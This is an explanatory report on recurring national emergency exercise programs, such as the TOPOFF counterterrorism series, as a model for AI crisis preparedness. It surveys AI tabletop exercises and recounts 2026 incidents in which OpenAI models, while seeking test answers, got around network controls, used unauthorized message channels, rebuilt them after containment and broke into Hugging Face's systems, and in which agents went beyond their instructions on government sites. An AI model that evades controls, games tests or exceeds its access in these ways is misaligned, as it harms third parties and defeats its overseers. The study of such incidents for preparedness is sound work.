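# Standing national exercise programs as a model for AI crisis preparedness

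## What is a standing exercise program, and why consider one for AI?

A standing exercise program is a recurring series of emergency rehearsals. One organization has a duty to hold them, an office runs them on a schedule, observers judge the results by a set method, and someone must then fix what went wrong. The United States runs such a program for disasters of every kind, and the United Kingdom has its own. The North American power industry rehearses attacks on the grid, and operators of American nuclear plants rehearse accidents while federal inspectors grade their performance. AI has now produced emergencies too, though only small ones so far, so it is reasonable to ask whether the same kind of program could prepare governments and AI companies for larger ones.

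### What an exercise is

Emergency managers hold exercises to test a plan, to train the people who would carry it out, and to find gaps nobody had noticed. The last two aims conflict somewhat, because training tends to go best when participants mostly succeed, while a search for gaps goes best when something fails. Planners therefore have to decide early which they want more.

An exercise can look just like a research wargame, with people around a table arguing about how to respond to a crisis, but the organizers want to learn different things. Researchers run a wargame to understand a problem, such as how two governments might talk themselves into escalation, and they can learn from it even if no player holds the job they are acting out. An exercise tests an organization's actual plan with the people who hold the jobs, and someone is obliged to act on what it finds about that organization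 and plan. The distinction is not sharp, since American exercise doctrine lists "games" among its exercise types, but a good wargame can inform every participant without making any organization better prepared.

Exercises come in several types, which increase in cost and realism. For example, a county might have a plan for a chlorine leak from a tank car in a rail yard at the edge of a town. At a seminar, the emergency manager explains the plan to new staff, who don't have to make any decisions. In a tabletop exercise, the manager, the fire chief, a hospital administrator and someone from the railroad talk through their response together, without moving any trucks, while a facilitator introduces developments such as the wind turning toward a school. In a drill, staff actually carry out a single task against the clock, such as sending a shelter warning from the dispatch center to every phone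 in the area.

A functional exercise runs in real time. The county staffs its operations center, and officials take calls and issue orders, but people in a back room play the fire crews from a script. In a full-scale exercise, real crews drive out, put on their suits and carry volunteers made up as casualties to a hospital that has set up its showers.

Different kinds of exercise reveal different problems, so a more elaborate one is not always better. A morning's tabletop exercise may be enough to show that the county and the railroad each expect the other to order the evacuation, but people have to go into the field to discover that their radios don't work together.

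Everyone at an exercise has one of a few roles. Players respond as they would in their jobs. Controllers run the scenario, keep it safe, and release the injects, which are pieces of news that force a decision. Evaluators watch without helping and take notes against objectives that the planners wrote in advance. In the chlorine exercise, a controller delivers an inject at 9:20 by phoning the operations center and pretending to be the school's principal. An evaluator notes that the shelter warning went out 41 minutes later because the duty officer, the only person who usually approved such warnings, was on a plane, and the deputy did not know that the plan let her approve them too.

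### What makes a program standing

That finding is useful only if the deputy hears about it, and this is where a standing program differs from a single event. A standing program has five parts. The first is a mandate, usually a law, regulation or government order, that requires somebody to hold exercises and ideally requires others to take part. The second is an owner, an office with staff and a budget that is responsible for the whole series. The third is a schedule, so participants know years ahead when their turn comes. The fourth is a common evaluation method, so the owner can compare this year's 41 minutes with next year's figure. The fifth is follow-up, in which the finding goes into a written report with a correction, a named person responsible and a due date. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) includes this step in its Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program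 (HSEEP). At the next exercise, the controllers can put the duty officer on a plane again to test whether the correction worked.

A county that held the same exercise only once, because a grant covered it, could learn the same thing about its deputy, but nobody would be responsible for telling her. She might leave within two years, and there would be no later exercise to show whether her successor knew more.

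One-off exercises have advantages. They need no legislation, they can address a threat that appeared last month, and every standing program began with a first event. A standing program can also become a formality, with players who have learned how to pass and officials who mark findings as resolved without fixing the problems. The five parts therefore make learning possible but don't guarantee it.

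### What "loss of control" means

An exercise program for AI needs emergencies to rehearse, as emergency managers rehearse a chlorine leak, but the terms for AI emergencies are less settled. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines "loss of control" as situations in which nobody has control of one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible." *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that definition and builds a scheme for responding to such events.

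The definition covers cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is impossible. Gruetzemacher points out that if it is impossible, there is no response to plan. The only useful work is to harden infrastructure beforehand to prevent that situation. An exercise program can therefore rehearse only the "extremely costly" cases, along with smaller events that might grow into them.

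Within that half, Gruetzemacher separates adversarial from accidental cases. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. In an accidental case, people lose control for structural reasons, without any person or AI system trying to take over. In one of his examples, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) interact too fast for people to oversee. In another, agents fall into an automated race for a resource, such as energy or financial liquidity, and drain it before anyone can step in.

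For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. Against an adversary that adapts, he recommends escalating in steps, from closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems, to shutting down networks and denying computing power, and finally to cutting electricity and production, which would do catastrophic harm to the public. The top steps need authorization at the national security level.

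Rehearsing a circuit breaker is fairly familiar work. Participants trip it, then check whether it works and whether people know how to restart. An adversarial case is harder to stage because someone has to play an opponent that reacts to the players, and the players have to include officials with the authority to turn off things that people depend on. The players also have to rehearse a second phase, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization. A contained system may have left dormant copies elsewhere, and if responders lift containment before dealing with those copies, they will face the same threat again.

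Others define loss of control differently from the Safety Report. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would include a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend, Rozen reported for Reuters. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no common one. They worry that a loose definition will cause false alarms that would discredit the subject, and that officials will miss early warnings without a clear one. They propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

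This scale is probably more useful to an exercise planner than any single definition, since a scenario can start as a deviation and get worse until the players either stop it or fail to. Stix and colleagues also argue that malfunctions could set off a loss of control even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right aims. That is a reason to have emergency response plans whatever one expects from alignment research.

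### The incidents of July and September 2026

Planners no longer have to invent the opening of such a scenario. In the summer of 2026, models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The models were being tested on their hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated with one another through unauthorized channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, though OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The company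 called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

This was not loss of control by the Safety Report's definition, because both companies stopped the activity without extreme cost. It looks like a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. It fits less neatly into Gruetzemacher's two categories, because the agents were seeking test answers and were not evidently trying to escape human control, which sounds accidental, but they adapted to countermeasures much as an adversary would. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on July 5, after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The team rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' improvised message board, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. This fits Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment too early rather well, though he had far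 larger events in mind.

The sequence of who knew what is the part that an emergency manager would recognize:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident; the leaders handling it do not know of the message board or grasp its significance |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
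| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its involvement |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting inside OpenAI and the alert that led to a full understanding of the incident, and Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI knew that it was the source. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's team had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its side and begun containment when the two companies made contact. In early July, one group of employees lacked information that it needed and another group had. The deputy in the chlorine exercise is an example of the same problem, which is the sort that exercises exist to find, though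 it is impossible to say whether an exercise would have found this one. Gruetzemacher's framework sets detection and verification outside its scope, but those were the stages that took the time in July. An exercise that opened with everyone already agreed that an AI system was loose would have skipped these difficult stages.

Afterward, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and extended its automated monitoring. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

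A real test came within weeks, on September 20, when a research model in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did get through, but monitoring caught it. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report from China's state broadcaster, relays OpenAI's timings: an alert within 15 minutes, human review three minutes after that, and a stop to the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI rated the incident less severe than the earlier one.

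Two and a half hours is much longer than 30 minutes, but that does not prove that anyone broke the rule, which applies only to the highest-priority alerts. This may not have been one. A timed drill could show in an afternoon how long it takes to get from alarm to shutdown, and who hesitates and why, without involving a live model.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that training resumed on October 1, after the company had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during the training of frontier models. The story dates the incident to September 2, while the earlier accounts give September 20. The company also began probing its own infrastructure for ways a model might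 escape, which tests the barriers but shows little about what people do once a barrier has failed.

OpenAI did learn without an exercise program. Its monitoring took weeks to raise the decisive alarm in the summer and minutes in September, and real incidents are probably the best way to learn. But Hugging Face bore some of the harm, and what was learned remains mostly inside one company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a similar point in July: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, KSL reported. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that OpenAI also warned several federal agencies after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching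 government websites. Each of these organizations needs somebody who knows what to do with such a warning.

OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon. Both incidents, both pauses and two overhauls of the company's safeguards happened between May and October of one year. An episode like that could begin and end between disaster exercises held every two years.

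## What AI crisis exercises have been held so far?

Government agencies, research institutes and AI companies have held AI emergency exercises since at least June 2024. Nearly all have been tabletop exercises lasting a few hours. In most scenarios, a person attacks an AI system or uses one to attack something else. Only a few involve an AI system that nobody controls, and as of early December 2026 no government appears to have announced its own loss-of-control exercise.

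### Hackers, criminals and foreign armies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and other agencies defend against hackers, ran the federal government's first AI security tabletop exercise with industry on June 13, 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, they came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and other companies, and from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. They practiced responding to a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, focusing on who should share what information with whom. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, but Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) quoted an official saying it explored "threats we are seeing now."

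CISA wanted the results for a playbook on AI security incidents, which it was drafting and was due to finish by the end of 2024. At a second exercise, it tested the draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. It published the finished *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 as a guide to voluntary information sharing by companies. Although the playbook is not binding, CISA had written a plan and tested it with people who might have to use it, which most later exercises did not do.

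The blogger josephtlucas, who took part in the first exercise, praised it in *Thoughts* but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. A cloud provider and a security vendor know different things and have different reasons to keep quiet, and even where a channel exists, companies may stay silent because sharing looks riskier than it is worth. josephtlucas also asked whether an AI security incident really differs from an ordinary one. The Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 at least partly answered that question, because the AI systems were the intruders, whereas players in Reston had practiced for the compromise of an AI system. OpenAI took part in the 2024 exercise, but its slow response two years later isn't much evidence against the exercise, since the players had rehearsed a different problem.

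The US Army's exercise had a more commercial purpose. On April 27, 2026, it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for half a day, according to the US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders can respond. The executives had to identify existing AI tools that would help. The head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 items to work on, none of them a specific product, and the Army planned to start pilots of promising tools within 30 to 90 days. An earlier edition, in September 2025, gathered about 15 chief executives and led to a program to speed up AI adoption across the Army. Both events probably helped the Army decide what to buy or build, but neither tested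 how anyone would respond to an emergency.

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that evaluates AI models) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed a tabletop exercise for senior policymakers and ran it in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., July 2026) presents the findings. At each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed and funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it, and the cabinet could no longer contain the problem by pressuring one company.

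The scenario involved criminal misuse, not loss of control. FlowGPT did what its users asked, and the cabinet could look for those users or persuade the developer to cut them off. Some of the difficulties would also arise in a loss-of-control crisis. Players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding. They had no independent way to evaluate the model, so they relied on the developer, which had reasons to play down the risks. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project.

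A loss of control would probably make the government more dependent on the developer, which might be the only organization able to recognize its own agents. The officials' request that developers routinely share information seems more useful in that situation than their concern about open weights. The officials also found that specific, practical advice to the organizations most at risk worked better than broad public warnings or silence.

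### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND Europe's parent organization, the American nonprofit research institute RAND, had already used the same format many times. Its "Day After AGI" exercises are named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person can. They last two hours and require no preparation, so researchers can repeat them with many groups. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, according to RAND researcher Rich Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

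Most of the published results concern other kinds of crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China begins a $200 billion push for AGI and an American company then says it has achieved AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), covers 26 games about economic disruption. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises to study how businesses and civil society could help manage the risks.

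RAND ran its loss-of-control scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format designed for groups of 10 to 16. The players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor.

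In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to recommend a response.

All four groups found that the best response depended on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's cooperation quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread. The government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation,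 so wrongly blaming China might make an enemy of its most useful partner.

Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give players more time, but they would still have to decide whether to call Beijing or threaten it.

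In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The players now needed a good many things that they believed the government lacked:

- **Selective shutdown.** All the groups wanted to turn off the most dangerous machines without turning off everything, but they doubted that the government could do so. It would need to know which systems were in use and get help from the companies that made them, some of them abroad. Some players wanted physical switches, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over a network.
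- **Rapid analysis of AI models.** Players wanted to capture copies of the agents, trace their origin, and establish whether someone had released them on purpose. Much of the expertise for this is inside AI companies.
- **A way to fight back.** Ideas ran from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, but players were unsure how best to attack the agents.
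- **Working communications and backups.** One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications. All the groups wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care.
- **A channel to China.** Every group wanted one in place before a crisis.

They also disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, because some feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

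The four runs are fairly weak evidence of what the US government would do, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. The third group had one official and 11 analysts. The runs are better evidence of which questions would come up, because different groups independently got stuck on attribution and shutdown. The list of missing capabilities is still a set of requests, and nobody has shown that a group with those capabilities would do better, though Smith and colleagues proposed rerunning the scenario with some of them available.

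The design also skips the step that players found hardest, which was identifying the attacker. They are unable to do so in the first turn, and then they learn the answer from the briefing. In a real incident, investigators would have to collect logs from companies, weigh contradictory reports, and persuade skeptical officials that no foreign government was involved. The second turn may also make the crisis too severe. Many players thought an effective response to agents so widespread might be nearly impossible, which would make this one of Gruetzemacher's unrecoverable cases. A version that stopped a few days earlier, with the agents in a handful of data centers, would probably teach a crisis team more.

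### Other attempts to rehearse loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran an exercise that opened with a scenario closer to the events of 2026. On April 8, 2025, at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, along with indications that China might have achieved AGI. Participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others, and had to act on incomplete information. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual." He also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every such threat. The institute used the results to inform its research on loss of control and human oversight.

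The nearest thing to a government exercise on the subject took place two weeks earlier in Ottawa. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, hosted a full-day workshop for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, participants considered five possible states of AI in 2030, including a superintelligence that nobody could control. They discussed what each would mean for policy but did not have to manage an unfolding emergency. The recommended response to the uncontrollable superintelligence was international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it.

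AI companies rehearse for crises in private, and some of their planning is about influencing the laws that would follow one. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies could influence the resulting legislation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams also hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, but did not describe them. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well rehearse containment too, but outsiders cannot tell how well they do it.

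Governments don't announce all their exercises, so a classified one on loss of control may exist. Current US officials also played in Robot Insurgency, and a British government institute helped develop the European sessions. But public information suggests that, months after the incidents at OpenAI, governments had still mostly rehearsed loss of control by joining exercises run by others.

### How these compare with a standing program

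No law appears to require any of these exercises or to oblige a company to attend. On the other four parts of a standing program they differ more:

| Exercises | Owner | Schedule | Evaluation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Its partnership with industry | Two in 2024 | Written objectives | A published playbook |
| RAND's series | A RAND research center | When enough players are available | Notetakers record the issues players raise | Reports and further runs |
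| European sessions | RAND Europe and partners | One in each of three countries | Researchers' findings from the discussions | A report |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The institute | Once | No published method | Further research |
| Army | Office of the Principal Cyber Advisor | Two in eight months | No published method | 19 items, with pilots planned |
| Companies' internal exercises | Each company | Not public | Not public | Not public |

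Of the organizations that have run AI crisis exercises, RAND is the best placed to keep running them. It has staff, a repeatable method, and money from its own operations and philanthropic donors, so it doesn't need a government's permission to continue. Its independence also means that it can advise an agency to fix a problem but can't require it to.

RAND also repeats its exercises differently from a standing program, giving the same scenario to new people each time. This shows how widely opinions vary but can't show whether any organization has learned. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which is sensible in research but makes the runs even harder to compare.

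The government exercises did best on follow-up. CISA produced a document that companies could use, and the Army set a deadline of weeks for starting its pilots, although both were working on ordinary cyberdefense. Robot Insurgency dealt with the harder problem and produced a longer list of things to fix, but it assigned no official to fix them. For example, all four groups asked for a channel to China, which would require a decision by a government that had not commissioned the exercise.

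## What did the TOPOFF exercises test and find?

TOPOFF, short for "top officials," was a series of four counterterrorism exercises that the US government held between 2000 and 2007. In each, fire crews, hospitals and emergency managers responded to simulated attacks in two or three places, while cabinet secretaries and governors were supposed to make the decisions they would face in a real attack. The organizers tried to get the officeholders themselves to take part, whereas RAND's Robot Insurgency used stand-ins for the president's advisers.

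### Why Congress asked for top officials

In July 1998 the Senate Appropriations Committee noted that agencies rehearsed for terrorist attacks many times a year, but that few of their top officials had ever "fully participated." It directed the attorney general and the head of FEMA to run a no-notice exercise for everyone who would have to manage the consequences of a real attack. They could choose to simulate a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The committee wanted the exercise in fiscal year 1999, but it took place in May 2000.

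Federal agencies held 201 counterterrorism exercises between June 1995 and June 1998, according to *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Only a third included state or local governments, and very few sent out people and equipment without warning. A companion report, *Issues to Be Resolved to Improve Counterterrorism Operations*, found that the FBI's field exercises gave its tactical teams good practice but generally left out the bureau's job of leading other agencies. FEMA had held only tabletop exercises. GAO also found that an interagency group never proposed the joint exercise program it was supposed to submit to senior officials for approval, so nobody had rehearsed some of the more complicated handovers of command.

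Senior officials often attended tabletop exercises, so they might have talked through an attack. But few had run a response in real time, with incomplete reports coming in and other agencies waiting for an answer.

### Plague in Denver

TOPOFF 2000 began in Denver and in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, on the same Saturday. *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) is an inside account of the Denver half by two Colorado health officials.

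In the scenario, terrorists secretly released plague bacteria at the city's performing arts center on Wednesday, May 17. The bacteria caused pneumonic plague, which infects the lungs and spreads from person to person. Symptoms take two or three days to appear, so active play started early on Saturday, May 20, when patients who seemed to have flu began to overwhelm the hospitals.

By the end of that day, 16 hospitals had reported 783 cases and 123 deaths. Three of the hospitals were real, and the exercise staff simulated the other 13. State employees reviewed mock medical records, analyzed laboratory specimens and interviewed patients. The totals rose to 1,871 cases and 389 deaths on the second day, when 307 patients needed help to breathe. On the third day, they reached 3,700 cases and 950 deaths.

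Despite the three-day delay, the health department had more trouble keeping count of cases than recognizing the outbreak, because the hospital staff who normally report infections were too busy with other work. But the department had received hints about which diseases to expect, so the exercise is weak evidence of how soon unprepared doctors would have suspected plague.

Decisions were slow even though, according to Hoffman and Norton, lines of authority were clear and a new state law had created a 19-member committee to advise the governor in an epidemic. The health department also had to work with the FBI, the US attorney, FEMA and other agencies that it barely knew. They conferred by telephone, and so many people joined the calls that decision-making became "inefficient, although not impossible." A meeting in one room might have been quicker, but each agency preferred its own command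 center. Inglesby, Grossman and O'Toole (2001), in *Plague on Your City*, also identified leadership and decision-making as problems.

One decision was who should get preventive antibiotics. The governor's committee could limit them to close contacts of patients, or also offer them to health workers, emergency crews and their families so that those workers would keep coming to work. It chose the wider group, though not unanimously.

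By then the hospitals had too many patients, and too few staff and empty rooms, to isolate people with plague. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness, reports that later in the exercise they were receiving up to ten times their normal number of patients. There were also too few public health workers to trace everyone who had been exposed. The state responded by ordering all two million people in metropolitan Denver to quarantine at home.

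With the spread supposedly under control, officials turned to finding hospital beds, staff and equipment. They had not worked out how two million people would get food after a few days, or how to identify the essential workers who would have to go out. By the third day they realized that demand for hospital care would not fall unless they put as much effort into stopping the spread as into treating the sick. Hoffman and Norton called this the most important lesson of the exercise. The lesson probably applies to a spreading AI agent too, since responders could put all their effort into restoring damaged systems while the agent reaches new ones.

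### The other attacks

In Portsmouth, the exercise opened at a mock road race, where a bomb containing mustard gas went off in a van, according to American City & County's *Drill tests response to terrorism*. Federal coordinators from the Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency reached the scene within an hour. But the National Response Team's *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001) says the agencies there never formed a true unified command to manage the incident jointly. This confused responders and wasted some of the available technical expertise.

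TOPOFF 2, held in May 2003 when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was only about ten weeks old, combined a simulated plague attack in Chicago with a simulated "dirty bomb" in Seattle, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. In Seattle, several agencies measured radiation without coordinating well, and officials did not understand the limits of the computer models that predicted where the material would go. The 64 participating hospitals in the Chicago area relied on telephones and faxes. According to the *TOPOFF 2 After Action Summary Report* (2003), faxes sent to all hospitals at once took up to two hours to go through. Staff copied figures onto forms by hand and faxed them to a collection point, where other staff added them up on another form before entering them into a computer. At one location, the telephone system was so overloaded that three amateur radio operators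 had to maintain contact with the other locations.

TOPOFF 3, in April 2005, simulated plague in New Jersey and a mustard gas and explosives attack in New London, Connecticut. The United Kingdom and Canada ran linked exercises at the same time. One objective was to manage the response under a new National Response Plan, but the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005) found a "fundamental lack of understanding" of the plan at every level of government. For example, players confused two federal officials with similar titles, one who represented the secretary of homeland security and another who could direct federal aid. Federal agencies also sent New Jersey a 10,000-bed mobile hospital that the state was not prepared to use.

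The timing made some of this confusion likely. DHS had released the plan only three months earlier, and the older plans formally remained in effect until the week after the exercise. Some players understandably went back to the plans they knew.

TOPOFF 4, in October 2007, simulated dirty bombs in Guam, Portland and Phoenix. The first response to the explosions was timely and well coordinated, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Top Officials 4 (TOPOFF 4) After Action Quick Look Report* (2007). Coordination worsened later. Responders set up more than one "unified command", and state and local agencies lost time because they did not know how to request federal help.

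| Exercise | Notice | Cost | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2000 | Month and cities public, dates withheld | About $3.5 million | Cabinet secretaries, two governors, dozens of other officials; no reliable total |
| TOPOFF 2 | Open, with seminars beforehand | Not in the official summary | Top officials from 25 agencies, plus 64 hospitals; no total in the official summary |
| TOPOFF 3 | Open | $21.5 million for the organizing office | More than 10,000 people |
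| TOPOFF 4 | Open | Not in the official quick-look report | More than 15,000 people |

The cost and attendance figures for TOPOFF 2000 come from StrategyPage's *Terrorism* (2000), a news summary written that week. The attendance figures for the other two exercises are official and come from the Department of Homeland Security's *The TOPOFF 3 Full-Scale Exercise* and *The TOPOFF 4 Full-Scale Exercise*. The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, gives higher figures of more than 20,000 for 2005 and more than 23,000 for 2007. The official 2007 figure describes federal, state, territorial and local participants, while the Black Vault's also includes foreign, volunteer and private-sector participants, which may explain the difference. The 2005 gap is harder to explain because that year's official count already includes those additional groups.

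### Surprise or preparation?

The Senate had asked for an exercise without notice, but the FBI disliked the idea. It told GAO that surprise exercises disrupt an agency's normal work, and that the main goal should be to train people to manage a crisis, "not to test how fast they can respond." GAO replied that speed also mattered because national policy relied on teams that could deploy rapidly, and that a surprise exercise would show whether an agency could call in its staff.

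TOPOFF 2000 was only partly a surprise. The Department of Justice announced the month and the cities but withheld the dates. In Colorado, organizers also hinted at the likely weekend, and the health department used about eight weeks of warning to assign 25 employees to response teams and equip a command center. The exercise therefore could not show how long it would take to assemble the same staff and equipment without warning.

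The exercise would have been unrealistic in some ways even if it had been a real surprise. Emergency crews drove to the scene without lights or sirens and obeyed traffic laws, according to a Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Nation to Test Its Response to Major Terrorist Attack*. This was sensible, but it makes their arrival times weak evidence of how quickly they would respond to a real attack.

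After the first exercise, the Senate recommended a regular cycle building up from seminars and tabletop exercises to a full-scale exercise every two years. TOPOFF 2 followed this "building-block" approach and introduced players to the scenario beforehand. This let them learn the procedures and meet the people they would work with, but it also gave them information they shouldn't have had. Many of the responders in Seattle already knew that the explosion was radiological, so the exercise could not properly test whether they would find out in time to protect themselves.

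The organizers of TOPOFF 3 tried to restore some uncertainty by feeding intelligence analysts reports about a fictional terrorist network, starting thirty days before the simulated attacks. The reports came with dossiers that included photographs and driver's license numbers. The analysts identified acts they could have prevented, but the organizers played down prevention so that analysts and law enforcement could work through their full procedures and keep supplying information to the other players once the attacks began.

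Full-scale exercises also test slow events poorly, however much notice the players get. In 2000 the presidential disaster declaration came faster than planners had expected, which cut short the test of what agencies would do without one. In 2005 federal field offices opened at once, when in reality they would have taken six or seven days, longer than the exercise lasted. TOPOFF 2 ended before half of the people infected in Chicago had reached the medical system. Planners can skip ahead in the scenario, but then the players don't practice coping with the wait.

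Open exercises are probably better for teaching people a new plan, and surprise exercises for finding out whether an organization notices trouble and alerts the right people. Surprise exercises would have been more relevant to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when early warning signs did not reach the people who needed them. An announced exercise would test that poorly, because everyone would be expecting a warning. One compromise would be to announce the large exercise but run short, unannounced drills of the first few hours.

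### Did the top officials really play?

Two months before TOPOFF 2000, Cloud (2000), in *U.S. Plans for Mock Terrorist Attacks Get Mixed Response From Top Officials*, predicted that most top officials probably wouldn't pay much attention. Some did take part, but senior officials' participation was less sustained than in TOPOFF 2 in 2003, according to the official summary of the later exercise.

In 2003 the secretaries of homeland security and of health and human services took part in the exercise, and the health department staffed its command center around the clock. Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, declared a "snow day" so people in the affected areas could stay home, according to *Too Strange to be Just Fiction*, a legal study of the exercise. Mayors and governors sometimes played themselves and sometimes sent senior aides.

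Fixed dates probably helped, since a cabinet secretary can set aside time for an exercise only if the date is known in advance. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the attacks of September 11, 2001 had happened in between and a new department wanted to show what it could do.

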